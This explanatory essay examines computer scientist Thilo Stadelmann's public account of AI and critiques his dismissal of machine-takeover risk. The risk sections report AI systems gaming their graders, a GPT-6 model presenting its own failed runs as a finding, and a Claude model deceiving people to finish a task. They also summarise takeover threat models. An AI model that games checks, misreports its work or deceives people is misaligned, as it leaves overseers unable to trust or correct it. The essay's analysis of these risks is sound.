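# Thilo Stadelmann on AI, its risks and its regulation

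## Who is Thilo Stadelmann, and how does he explain AI to the public?

Thilo Stadelmann is a computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in Winterthur, Switzerland, where he directs the Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Most of his research concerns pattern recognition, the branch of computing that looks for regularities in images, sound and other measurements. Since 2023 he has also often spoken and written for the general public about what AI is and how much people should fear it. He argues that AI is a statistical tool and that the fear of a machine takeover comes more from people's worldviews than from the technology. He is more concerned that people will give up their freedom and growth for convenience.

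### Career and business interests

Stadelmann studied in Giessen and Marburg and took his doctorate at Marburg in 2010 with work on multimedia analysis and voice recognition. He then spent two and a half years at the company TWT as a software architect, team lead and finally head of IT, according to his ZHAW profile, *Prof. Thilo Stadelmann, Dr. rer. nat*. His speakers' agency, Premium Speakers, says he worked on software for vehicle development and driver assistance in those years. He came to ZHAW as a senior lecturer in February 2013, became a professor in 2018 and has run the centre since April 2021.

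His research is applied, and companies usually bring the problems. In *A guide to AI* (2025), Stadelmann lists some of the systems his centre has built with partners: software that cuts newspaper pages into separate articles, that turns scanned sheet music into a machine-readable score, that removes traces of a patient's movement from CT images, and that monitors intensive-care patients to reduce false alarms. He adds that ChatGPT and similar products had not been able to replace any of them.

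An episode from his field may explain some of his caution. In 2009 he predicted that moderately better machine learning would make voice recognition much more human-like, and in 2018 he and his colleagues reported that it had. A closer study that he co-wrote in 2024 found otherwise. The networks could in principle have learned how a voice unfolds over time, but in training they learned an easier way to get the right answer. Stadelmann recounts his mistake in a footnote to the guide, where he writes that the systems "cheated".

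He also has a commercial stake in AI. He co-founded AlpineAI AG in 2023 and sits on its board. The company sells a ChatGPT-like assistant, built on open-source models, to public authorities, hospitals and other customers with sensitive data. Premium Speakers, which has marketed his talks since May 2023, calls the product SwissGPT. The guide recommends "specialized companies like AlpineAI" to organisations that want more control over their data, though it also mentions running a model locally. AlpineAI also supplies the test case for his university project on "pro-human" AI design, according to ZHAW.

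He is open about this. The affiliation appears on the first page of the guide and usually on his lecture slides, although in the script of his best-known talk he appears only as a professor. His commercial interest matters most for his advice about buying and adopting AI, because a firm that sells AI tools benefits when customers are calm about them. It matters much less for his explanation of how the technology works, which readers can check against a textbook.

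### Public work since 2021

In *«Müssen proaktiv neue Technologien miteinbeziehen»*, an early interview in the trade magazine Technik und Wissen, Stadelmann and the head of BW-TEC, a family firm, discussed what AI could do for small and medium-sized companies. The interview dates from his time as scientific director of the initiative ZHAW digital, between 2019 and early 2021.

In *Herr Stadelmann, werden einst Roboter unsere Alten pflegen?*, Sommerhalder (2021) interviewed Stadelmann for helveticcare, a Swiss website on care and old age, and asked whether robots would one day look after the elderly. He replied that AI already did impressive things but had limits where people would not expect them. It could check legal contracts or suggest a diagnosis from a medical image, since such tasks are repetitive and need little context, but it could not answer his emails or empty his dishwasher, because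 those tasks vary too much.

The remark about email was soon out of date. On 2 April 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Stadelmann (2023) gave the talk *ChatGPT etc* at the Meilener KI Dialog, an event near Zurich. He showed the audience how a chatbot drafts texts, summarises and collects ideas. His rule of thumb was that the tool works very well, and makes the work about five times faster, as long as the user can check the result. A conversation about the first Moon landing on his slides happens to show why checking matters. ChatGPT correctly names Neil Armstrong as commander of Apollo 11, but a few answers later it also gives that title to Michael Collins, who piloted the command module.

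Later that month he gave the talk that, by his own account, began his campaign against needless fear of AI. In *Die Macht der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The power of artificial intelligence"; Stadelmann, 2023), he addressed a Christian audience in Berlin in openly Christian language. He told his listeners to try AI out and look for the good they could do with it, and said that in complex times only faith supplies final arguments for hope. In the same year he, Pascal Kaufmann and the neuroscientist Benjamin Grewe wrote an article for Finanzen und Wirtschaft, a newspaper for investors and managers. Its headline translates as "ChatGPT heralds a tech revolution". The guide later cites the article for the idea of a "utility revolution", meaning that the underlying technology dates from 2017 but ChatGPT let more people see a use for it within five minutes.

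In October 2024 Stadelmann spoke at the Faraday Institute in Cambridge, which studies the relation between science and religion. There, in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), he set out the distinction between two meanings of "AI" that he uses throughout his later work. He also forecast that the technology would become much more refined over the next two years, with no fundamental leaps. He had told the audience in Meilen the same thing in nearly the same words eighteen months earlier.

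Most of the texts for general readers date from 2025. The guide came out in January as a white paper from Global Resilience Publishing, and a German version opens a Springer volume on AI in business. Both versions are for managers and other educated people without technical training. In April he wrote a short piece on what AI is for Die Volkswirtschaft, a Swiss magazine on economic policy, and spoke at TEDxZHAW, his university's edition of the TED talks. In a note at the end of the script, Stadelmann's *How not to fear AI* (2025), he writes that he went through twelve versions of the slides, wrote out a talk in full for the first time, and rehearsed a draft on his colleagues at least once a day. An article on how governments should assess AI risk, written for officials and the scholars who study them, went online the same year in the journal Public Money & Management.

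Stadelmann then published two essays on his blog in late 2025. *AI in 2035* sketches a hopeful future without a fundamental leap towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. *Pro-human AI design* introduces his method for building AI products that do not wear down human capacities.

In 2026 Stadelmann turned to more specialised readers. The publication list on his academic website includes a 15 March paper in the journal AI and Ethics, written with Philipp Merkt and Kasey Barr, on what the statistical nature of machine learning means for uses where an error may kill people. It also includes a contribution two weeks later to a symposium on emergency and disaster medicine in Idstein, Germany, and a conference paper in Dornbirn, Austria, on 21 May, with first results on pro-human design. A chapter for a handbook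 on AI, religion and ethics is due to appear.

ZHAW also lists regular contributions to the Swiss television news magazine 10 vor 10, the newspaper NZZ and the free daily 20 Minutes. Some of the coverage is not independent of him. Albisser summarised the TEDx talk for Technik und Wissen in *Warum man KI nicht fürchten muss* and gave Stadelmann as the source of the text. Speaker agencies also publish friendly portraits. Leading Minds interviewed him for *Artificial intelligence, the key to increasing efficiency in the company* the morning after he had been on stage in Davos during the World Economic Forum.

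### Cats, dogs and the next word

Stadelmann gives every audience much the same technical explanation, in which AI means mimicking intelligent behaviour with a computer, by whatever method works. The guide compares the field to a toolbox with two main compartments. One holds methods that apply logic to stored facts or search through possible sequences of steps. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue worked this way, and route planners still do. The other holds machine learning, which practically every AI system now in the news depends on.

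Stadelmann introduces machine learning with the task of telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Nobody can write rules that do this reliably, because every rule about fur or head shape has exceptions, but it is easy to collect correctly labelled examples. So the programmer picks a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the computer changes these numbers until the function fits the examples.

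To make this visible he shrinks each photograph to two pixels. Their values, x₁ and x₂, turn the picture into a point on a flat chart. Pictures of dogs have something in common, so their points gather in one region, and those of cats gather in another. A straight line can then run between them:

θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ = 0

The three θs are the parameters. For any picture the computer works out the left-hand side. If the result is zero or more, it answers "dog"; if the result is negative, it answers "cat". In the form familiar from school the same line is x₂ = mx₁ + b, with slope m = −θ₁/θ₂ and intercept b = −θ₀/θ₂, so that changing the parameters turns and shifts the line. (The printed guide leaves out the two minus signs and numbers the pixels inconsistently, which does no harm to the argument.)

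An example with invented numbers shows what training does. Suppose the parameters start at θ₀ = −1, θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 2, and there are three labelled pictures: dogs at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7), and a cat at (0.8, 0.3). The formula gives 0.6 for the first dog and −1.2 for the cat, both on the correct side. For the second dog it gives −0.2, so the computer wrongly answers "cat". Raising θ₀ to −0.7 moves the line down a little. The results become 0.9 for the first dog, −0.9 for the cat and 0.1 for the second dog, which are all correct.

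A person could find that change by eye with three pictures, but with millions the computer needs a procedure. In *How not to fear AI*, Stadelmann identifies it as the chain rule of differentiation, which many people learn at school. The rule is used to calculate how much the error would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. The computer then adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

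This works best when the function gives a probability rather than a yes or no, because a probability changes smoothly as the line moves. The talk therefore gives the function as p(y | x₁, x₂), the probability of the category y given the two visual features. A common way to get a probability is to pass the result of the formula through an S-shaped curve, which turns large positive values into numbers near 1 and large negative ones into numbers near 0. The misjudged dog's score of −0.2 then becomes a 45 per cent probability of being a dog, which rises to about 52 per cent after the adjustment. The probability that the model assigns to all three correct labels together rises from about 0.22 to 0.27. In statistics, searching for the parameters that make this probability as large as possible is called maximum likelihood, and it is the basis for the guide's claim that such a model has a "purely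 statistical view of the world".

Real photographs have millions of pixels, and no straight line separates their subjects, so the programmer replaces the line with a neural network. This is a much more flexible function, with up to billions of parameters, that can bend the boundary into almost any shape. The learning principle stays the same. There is still good reason to expect correct answers on new pictures if the examples were numerous enough and resembled the pictures the system will be given later. The model will not learn what was missing from the data.

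The step to a large language model (LLM), the engine of products such as ChatGPT, needs only a different kind of example. The input is now a stretch of text and the output is whatever comes next. The text arrives in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model estimates

p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, …, xᵢ₋C)

that is, the probability of each possible next token given the C tokens before it. C is the length of the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account, and it can reach millions of words. In the appendix to his Faraday slides Stadelmann uses Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must obey human orders. After the words "a robot must", a well-trained model should give "obey" a high probability. To write a whole answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

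This accurately describes how these systems start out, and few explanations get from school algebra to ChatGPT in so few steps. The TEDx talk skips a later step, shown in the Faraday appendix, in which companies train their chatbots further, partly on human judgements of which answers are better. A chatbot trained in this way still gives a probability for every next token, but the probabilities no longer simply reflect the text of the internet, because the extra training has shifted them towards answers that people preferred.

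Stadelmann concludes that, in daily use, a model can do well on average and still be quite wrong in a particular case, because a likely sentence need not be true. In Berlin he showed an example of hallucination, the usual term for fluent but false output. It was an English biography of him, apparently machine-written, that gave him a doctorate from the University of Stuttgart.

### Two meanings of "AI"

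Stadelmann traces the excitement around AI to its name. He writes in the guide that the field's founders chose "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s to attract money for what was really a science of complex computer applications. The name has provoked stronger feelings than other sciences do, and with them a cycle of hype and disappointment. He saw a low point of that cycle in 2014, when his university introduced AI into a computer science degree and colleagues asked whether anyone needed such "old hat".

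He therefore says the term "AI" has two meanings. In one sense, AI is a toolbox of methods that people can understand, study and put to good use. In the other, it is an "empty phrase" that people fill with hopes or fears according to their worldview, mostly drawn from science fiction. He thinks the two senses have only the name in common. He compares this with "black box", which can mean a flight recorder or anything too complicated to understand. Nobody confuses those meanings, and little would follow if they did. But speakers slide from one sense of AI to the other, sometimes within a single product announcement, and a great deal of money and political attention is at stake. In the TEDx talk, he suggests "extended intelligence" as an alternative name for anyone who finds it helpful, because in his view the technology can only extend what people are able to do.

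The distinction is useful to anyone reading a sales brochure or an alarming newspaper column, but it is less clear than he suggests, because the border between the two senses moves. In 2021 he considered a machine that answers one's email beyond AI's limits, yet by 2025 the guide predicted capable personal assistants within five years. Forecasts of what the toolbox will later be able to do are also hard to assign to either sense. Stadelmann assigns the boldest of them to the empty phrase. His main example is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Many researchers signed it, which lent it scientific weight, but he judged the dangers it described to be extrapolations from philosophy and ideology.

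## Does his account of machine limits show that AI takeover fears are unfounded?

Stadelmann's verdict on the letter rests on a technical argument. He says that because language models learn plausibility rather than truth, they differ in kind from human intelligence, and no known line of research leads from them to AGI. Since he thinks a machine takeover would require AGI, he attributes the fear of one to people's worldview rather than to engineering. His point about plausibility explains many of the errors that AI systems still make in late 2026. But it does not follow that takeover fears are unfounded, partly because a system need not think like a person to be dangerous.

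### The surgeon and the boy

In *How not to fear AI*, Stadelmann describes giving a changed version of an old riddle to a leading "reasoning" model, one that computes for a while before it answers. In the familiar version, a boy and his father have an accident, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The surgeon is his mother, which people miss if they assume that surgeons are men. Stadelmann stated outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, then asked who the surgeon is to the boy. After ten seconds, the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother and added that the riddle plays on the assumption that a surgeon is male.

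He explains that the original riddle appears many times on the web, so the answer "mother" has a very high probability after any similar text, and the few changed words have little effect on that. He expected such limits to remain with "GPT 5, 6, 7 et cetera" because researchers had no other principles to offer.

One wrong answer is weak evidence for such a broad forecast. Stadelmann does not name the model in the talk or say how many times he tried the question. People also make similar mistakes: when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's.

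Better evidence for the forecast came in October 2026 from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the group's own work. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This reading of the numbers was plausible but false, much as Stadelmann had predicted for a GPT-6.

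### Likely answers and rewarded answers

The explanation of the riddle fits a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) still describes machine-learning models in general as producing "the most likely predictions" given their training data. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

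In reinforcement learning a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Besides the people whose judgements shape chatbots, the grader may be another model or a program that checks the result. For a question x, it tries to make the average score as large as possible:

J(θ) = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y)

Here y runs over the possible answers, p(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to an answer, and r(x, y) is the score. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. With one common form of penalty, the best new probabilities are proportional to

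p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model gives "mother" a probability of 0.9 and "father" 0.1. The grader scores "father" 1 and "mother" 0, and β is 0.25. The weight of "father" is multiplied by e⁴, about 54.6, and rises to 5.46, while "mother" stays at 0.9. After rescaling so that the two add up to one, "father" has a probability of about 86 per cent.

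Such a model can still be wrong, so Stadelmann's basic warning still applies. He and his co-authors also write that existing methods for handling such errors treat symptoms without changing the statistical nature of machine learning. But the "most likely" answer is now the one that training rewarded, which may be rare on the web. When the grader is a program that checks proofs or runs code, training rewards answers for being correct.

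### What a DJ can make

Stadelmann compares human and artificial intelligence to a musician and a DJ. A DJ imitates some aspects of making music very well, but only by remixing recordings that musicians have made. In their 2026 paper, Stadelmann and colleagues add that new genres such as grunge could never have come from a DJ. On this view, AI interpolates between recorded samples of human behaviour, which makes it good at what its designers built it for and bad at almost everything else.

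Music history complicates the comparison, because mixing has produced a new genre. Hip-hop began in New York in the 1970s, when DJs used two turntables to repeat the drum breaks of existing records.

Recent mathematics is a harder test of his account. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by one of its internal Claude models. An operator is a rule for moving the points of a space, which in this problem has infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on such a space must map some smaller part of it, other than the zero point alone, into itself. The model constructed an operator with no such part. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the formal proof, which passed three independent proof checkers,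 and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Other results came in the same months. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. The division of labour is clearer in *A separably representable counterexample to Naimark's problem in ZFC* (2026), on a question about algebras of operators. The paper states that ChatGPT developed most of the new construction and proof, while the author examined the arguments and suggested clearer wording.

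*What the Machine Invented* (2026) comes closest to testing the analogy, because it looks for new methods in the mathematics that OpenAI's models produced and the company released in October. One result is an operator with no "hyperinvariant" subspace, which is a subspace preserved by every operator that commutes with the original one. The paper classifies a device used in that proof as a new construction and explains how it differs from earlier work.

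A defender of the analogy could point out that these proofs still recombine known steps, but so do proofs by people. If recombination can settle problems that specialists could not solve for decades, it is no longer clear what the DJ analogy shows machines cannot do.

Mathematics does suit machines unusually well, since a program can check every step and a system can try many bad ideas before finding a good one. Work without such a check fits Stadelmann's account better. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

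A related test asked models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This result roughly fits the comparison with a DJ, but it may not hold for long. Epoch has already dropped one task from its tests, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

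### Is there a path to AGI?

In *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, Stadelmann writes that "no plausible scientific path" leads to general or superhuman AI. He therefore calls existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control, purely hypothetical and says it "must not drive current policy". In their 2026 paper, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr are more careful and claim only that there is no "known path". Unlike a report that no path is known, the claim that none exists is a prediction about future research, and Stadelmann himself writes in the guide that forecasts about AI are reasonable for at most five years.

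Two of the works he cites for the claim deal with weaknesses in present systems. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against treating the intermediate text of a reasoning model as human-like thought, and Kumar and colleagues argue that a network can give the right outputs while being badly organised internally. Both are reasons to doubt that extending current methods will be enough, but neither rules out other methods. Stadelmann himself hopes for some of these. The guide predicts that ideas from neuroscience will produce systems with a better grasp of cause and effect, but "without AGI".

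The claim also depends on what counts as AGI, a term Stadelmann dismisses in the talk with "whatever this means precisely". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it narrowly, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. By that definition, he judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He still finds important gaps, but says they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. A wrong answer to the surgeon riddle is a simple error of this kind.

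Stadelmann's best support is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay he cites by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, since people decide what a system may access and can limit, monitor and audit it, much as they do with other dangerous technology. This argument is more useful than the claim about AGI because it could hold even if models became far more capable.

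Some researchers who take AGI seriously also expect it to take longer than those giving the loudest warnings do. Ege Erdil, for example, doubts that AI can speed up its own development as sharply as they assume. But he still expects AI to be able to do all human work eventually, whereas Stadelmann sees no plausible path to AGI.

### Kasparov, TESCREAL and the pause letter

Having set the technical case aside, Stadelmann explains the fear through TESCREAL. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined this acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping philosophies that they see behind the pursuit of AGI. In his talk, Stadelmann condenses them into one story, in which people are information processors on perishable hardware. In this story, machines can therefore match people and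 then keep improving without limit, and people should become more like machines to keep up.

In the guide, Stadelmann traces the story back to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the complete state of the world and can calculate its future. He says that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace meant to show that complete prediction was absurd. This misreads Laplace, who believed the universe was fully determined and used the demon to explain why people, who know much less, need probability. Even if the history were right, the comparison would not help much, because to take control an AI system would only have to do better than the people trying to stop it, not predict everything.

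These philosophies do have followers in the AI industry, which is useful to know when a company announces that superintelligence is coming. But the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, and philosophers call the mistake of assuming it does the genetic fallacy.

The story that opens the talk has a similar weakness. In the first game of a 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, could not understand one of the computer's moves. According to Stadelmann, who takes the story from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, a software bug had produced the move at random, but Kasparov took it for a sign of higher intelligence, lost his nerve and went on to lose the match. Stadelmann concludes that Kasparov lost because of his fear, not because of the machine's ability.

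He leaves out that Kasparov won that first game. Kasparov resigned the second in a position that analysts later thought he could have drawn, then lost the sixth and with it the match. Fear may well have played a part. Still, Deep Blue was strong enough to draw the other three games against the world champion, even though it played nothing like a person and relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. By 2006 a program on an ordinary computer could beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in a match. Kasparov misjudged one move, but his fear that people would soon be unable to beat such machines was only a few years early.

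Stadelmann's example of worldview in politics is the open letter of March 2023, which asks for a pause of at least six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He says in the talk that the letter contains no technical argument, and refers to a long podcast interview with Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped start the letter. The letter is short and consists largely of assertions, demands and rhetorical questions, so Stadelmann is right that it does not work out a technical case.

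The letter's notes do, however, cite research on AI risk, including a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent trained to obtain reward would, under certain assumptions, have an incentive to take control of the process that delivers the reward. Its signatories also complain that not even the newest systems' creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. This is a claim about engineering, and Stadelmann and colleagues agree with part of it. They write that a developer cannot work out from theory how well a particular model will do on a task and can only find out by testing it.

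As evidence that serious researchers reject the letter, the guide cites a statement by Gebru and three co-authors, who called the letter's risks hypothetical. Gebru is also one of the two people behind the TESCREAL analysis, so the two sources are not independent. The guide also finds "no scientific or technical arguments" in the community around Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI within a few years. His forecast may be wrong, but he extrapolates from growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which are technical quantities.

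### Learning to please the grader

The technical case for takeover risk has become easier to state since 2023, and it starts with reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of answers with a high score r, but r only approximates what people want, which nobody can write down exactly. If one answer deserves its score and another gets the same score by tricking the grader, the formula above increases the probability of both by the same factor. As models become more capable, they find more ways to trick graders, and graders find it harder to notice.

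Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, made this argument in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that models are learning to game their grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, spoke at the same event and compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Field also reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier that year, a Claude model deceived people outside the test to complete its task.

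Christiano, as quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. This does not require consciousness or hatred of humanity, so Stadelmann's account of how machines differ from people is no argument against it. Those differences may even make AI more worrying, since people are likely to be worse at foreseeing the mistakes of a system that works so differently from them.

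The probabilities in this debate are personal judgements. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees no single current method with better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Tricking a grader falls far short of ruling a country, and Christiano's short timeline depends on AI taking over AI research, but AI was weak at this in Epoch's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power also applies, because a system that cheats in a test can do only what its access allows.

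Stadelmann makes none of these objections to the argument itself when he calls the fear a product of worldview. His article on public policy suggests that the technology industry has used the fear to help its profits. That is a fair suspicion about some companies, but it fits Christiano poorly, who has just joined OpenAI's board and says that the laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

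This kind of uncertainty also weakens the case for ignoring risks because they are hypothetical. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that people who confidently dismiss AI risk are unreasonable whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it is not, because uncertainty about very high stakes is itself a reason for caution and research. Stadelmann leaves some room for this by recommending that governments monitor the evidence on longer-term risks, but he wants them to leave such risks out of policy as long as they appear hypothetical.

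### Hope as a worldview

Stadelmann was more open about the limits of his case in a 2023 conversation with Livenet, a Swiss Christian news site. In Livenet's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, he calls the idea that AI might become conscious and exterminate humanity ridiculous, and says he hears no technical argument from the pessimists, only worldview. But he adds that everyone's view of the future with AI, including his own, is in the end a question of worldview, and that believers may spread hope "with the same scientific right" because they trust in a loving God who has good plans for the world.

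This is a large concession, because if hope and fear have the same scientific standing, the way language models work cannot show that the hopeful are right. Understanding how they work can correct particular mistakes, such as the belief that a fluent chatbot must know what it is talking about, but it cannot settle the longer-term question. By 2025 Stadelmann no longer treated hope and fear equally. In the article on public policy, he attributes other people's opinions about AI risk to their worldviews but presents his own assessment as that of "an engineer and scientist".

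## Which AI risks does he take seriously, and why does he answer them with human dignity?

A machine takeover is only one of the ten AI risks that Stadelmann judges in *Debate: Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, his 2025 article for Public Money & Management. He took the list from AI Magazine, a trade publication, and writes that he chose it only because it was typical, so it reflects what people commonly worry about.

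| Risk | Stadelmann's verdict |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | Purely hypothetical |
| Dependence | A major risk to human autonomy |
| Power monopoly | Serious, because technology firms spend heavily in the hope of a monopoly |
| Ethical dilemmas | Numerous; chatbots trained to please are terrible advisers for people with serious mental illness |
| Misinformation | A lesser public concern, apart from crimes, because people will adapt |
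| Job displacement | Manageable for society, though individuals will feel the changes |
| Security threats | Real, but criminals and police seem fairly evenly matched for now |
| Data privacy | EU law is adequate in principle, but the industry largely ignores some of it |
| Lack of transparency | Solvable where people need an explanation, which is not everywhere |
| Bias and discrimination | Well understood; what remains is to apply the known remedies |

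The entry on ethical dilemmas fits badly with Stadelmann's dismissal of existential risk. He blames flattering chatbots on training models to match human preferences, the same weakness in training that worries Christiano. He accepts that this weakness already harms users, but does not ask what it might do in a more capable system.

### Jobs and fake content

He is calm about employment because he distinguishes jobs from tasks. He argues that AI automates tasks but cannot come close to automating the "glue" between them. His example in the guide is radiologists, whom forecasters once expected image-reading software to replace. Some places now have too few radiologists, because reading images is only a small part of their work.

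But a firm can need fewer people without automating any whole job. If AI takes over a fifth of a ten-person team's work, eight people can do the rest, and the firm can shrink the team by not replacing two people who leave. It may instead keep all ten if lower costs bring in more work, which is one possible explanation for the case of the radiologists.

US figures from late 2026 look more like a hiring slowdown than mass redundancy. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people firms never hired, and name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and over-hiring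 during the pandemic may explain part of it.

A shortfall of that size is about 1 per cent of American employment, so it is still fair to call it "manageable" for society as a whole. It probably falls most heavily on people looking for a first professional job. That should trouble Stadelmann more than it does, because beginners usually learn the "glue" by doing the simpler tasks first.

He has less support for his verdict on misinformation. He assumes that nobody can reliably recognise AI-generated content any more, but expects people to adapt because they hate being fooled. He thinks they will trust anonymous sources less and rely more on small, local and personal relationships. The guide more cautiously calls this "conceivable", and adds that people have always faked content and that only the scale is new.

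Close relationships are a poor filter, however. In India in 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp groups, often from people the readers knew, and mobs killed more than twenty people. Criminals can now clone a relative's voice to ask for money. A circle of friends also cannot check a report about a distant war. Stadelmann complains in *Pro-human AI design* that social media have split society into groups that can hardly talk to each other. A retreat into smaller circles of trust could make this worse.

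### Two ways to give up freedom

Stadelmann is inconsistent about how serious dependence is. In the guide, he says the greatest risk of AI is that people might opt out of "the essential struggles of being human". At the Faraday Institute, he listed dependence as a real risk for the medium term. But in *How not to fear AI*, he divides the ten risks into those he calls "existent, real" and fears that are exaggerated, controllable or hypothetical, and he puts dependence in the second group.

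Dependence is the risk he calls controllable, but a controllable risk can still be serious. His wish to calm people down in the talk probably explains the rest. Even there, he spends several minutes on dependence and describes it as the only way to lose one's freedom to AI.

It can happen, he says, because people credit a machine with competence it does not have. He imagines someone asking an all-knowing AI what to eat, what vocation to train for and whom to marry. He cites Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue as a precedent. The second game fits best, because Kasparov seems to have trusted the computer's judgement over his own when he resigned.

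People can also lose their freedom through convenience. Learning, like sport, involves some pain, and someone who lets AI write every essay and solve every problem may never develop the skill and character to use such powerful tools well. The guide therefore defends traditional lessons. Children should still learn to calculate, because it gives them a feeling for quantities, and to write, because it trains thinking. Stadelmann compares AI to a substance that can be a medicine or a drug, and wonders how pupils will motivate themselves when they can always get the answer with a few keystrokes.

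Trusting an incompetent machine is a factual mistake that education can correct and that becomes rarer as machines improve, while convenience becomes more tempting. Stadelmann's strongest worry, dependence on AI, therefore doesn't rest on his claim that AI will remain limited. If he is wrong about that, dependence will be a bigger problem than he expects.

He argues from examples rather than measurements, but an experiment supports part of what he says. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later unaided exam. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely avoided the harm. The experiment shows that easy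 answers can leave people less skilled and that the design of the tool matters, but it concerns one school subject and cannot show how AI affects character.

### Why dignity?

Stadelmann's remedy for dependence is for people to know their own worth. In the talk, he says that someone who does is not intimidated by a powerful tool and does not surrender to it. They also think enough of themselves to accept the effort that growth requires.

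The philosophy behind this comes from *Assessing deep learning* (2023), which Stadelmann wrote with Jan Segessenmann and Oliver Dürr of the Center for Faith & Society in Fribourg and Andrew Davison of the Faculty of Divinity in Cambridge. They warn against describing machines in human terms, as when people say that a program "understands", and against describing people in machine terms, as software running on the hardware of the brain.

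The paper argues that both habits confuse containing information with knowing something. A bus timetable contains the departure times but does not know them. Knowledge belongs to a whole living person. Words such as "hunger" make sense only to a being with a body that can go without food, and simulating a body does not produce real hunger.

Segessenmann and colleagues see a political danger in citizens coming to think of themselves as computational processes. Democracies give people rights that they do not give to machines, and thinking this way makes it hard to say why a person should not be as replaceable as a program. In their view, even someone who thinks a computer could model a human being completely would be wise not to act on that belief until the evidence is overwhelming.

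Many philosophers of mind would reject the first step. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, so a person could be a kind of information processor and still love, suffer and have plans. On their view, these things would give the person worth, whatever the brain turned out to be. Any bad effects of the machine view of people are a reason to handle it carefully, but not evidence that it is false.

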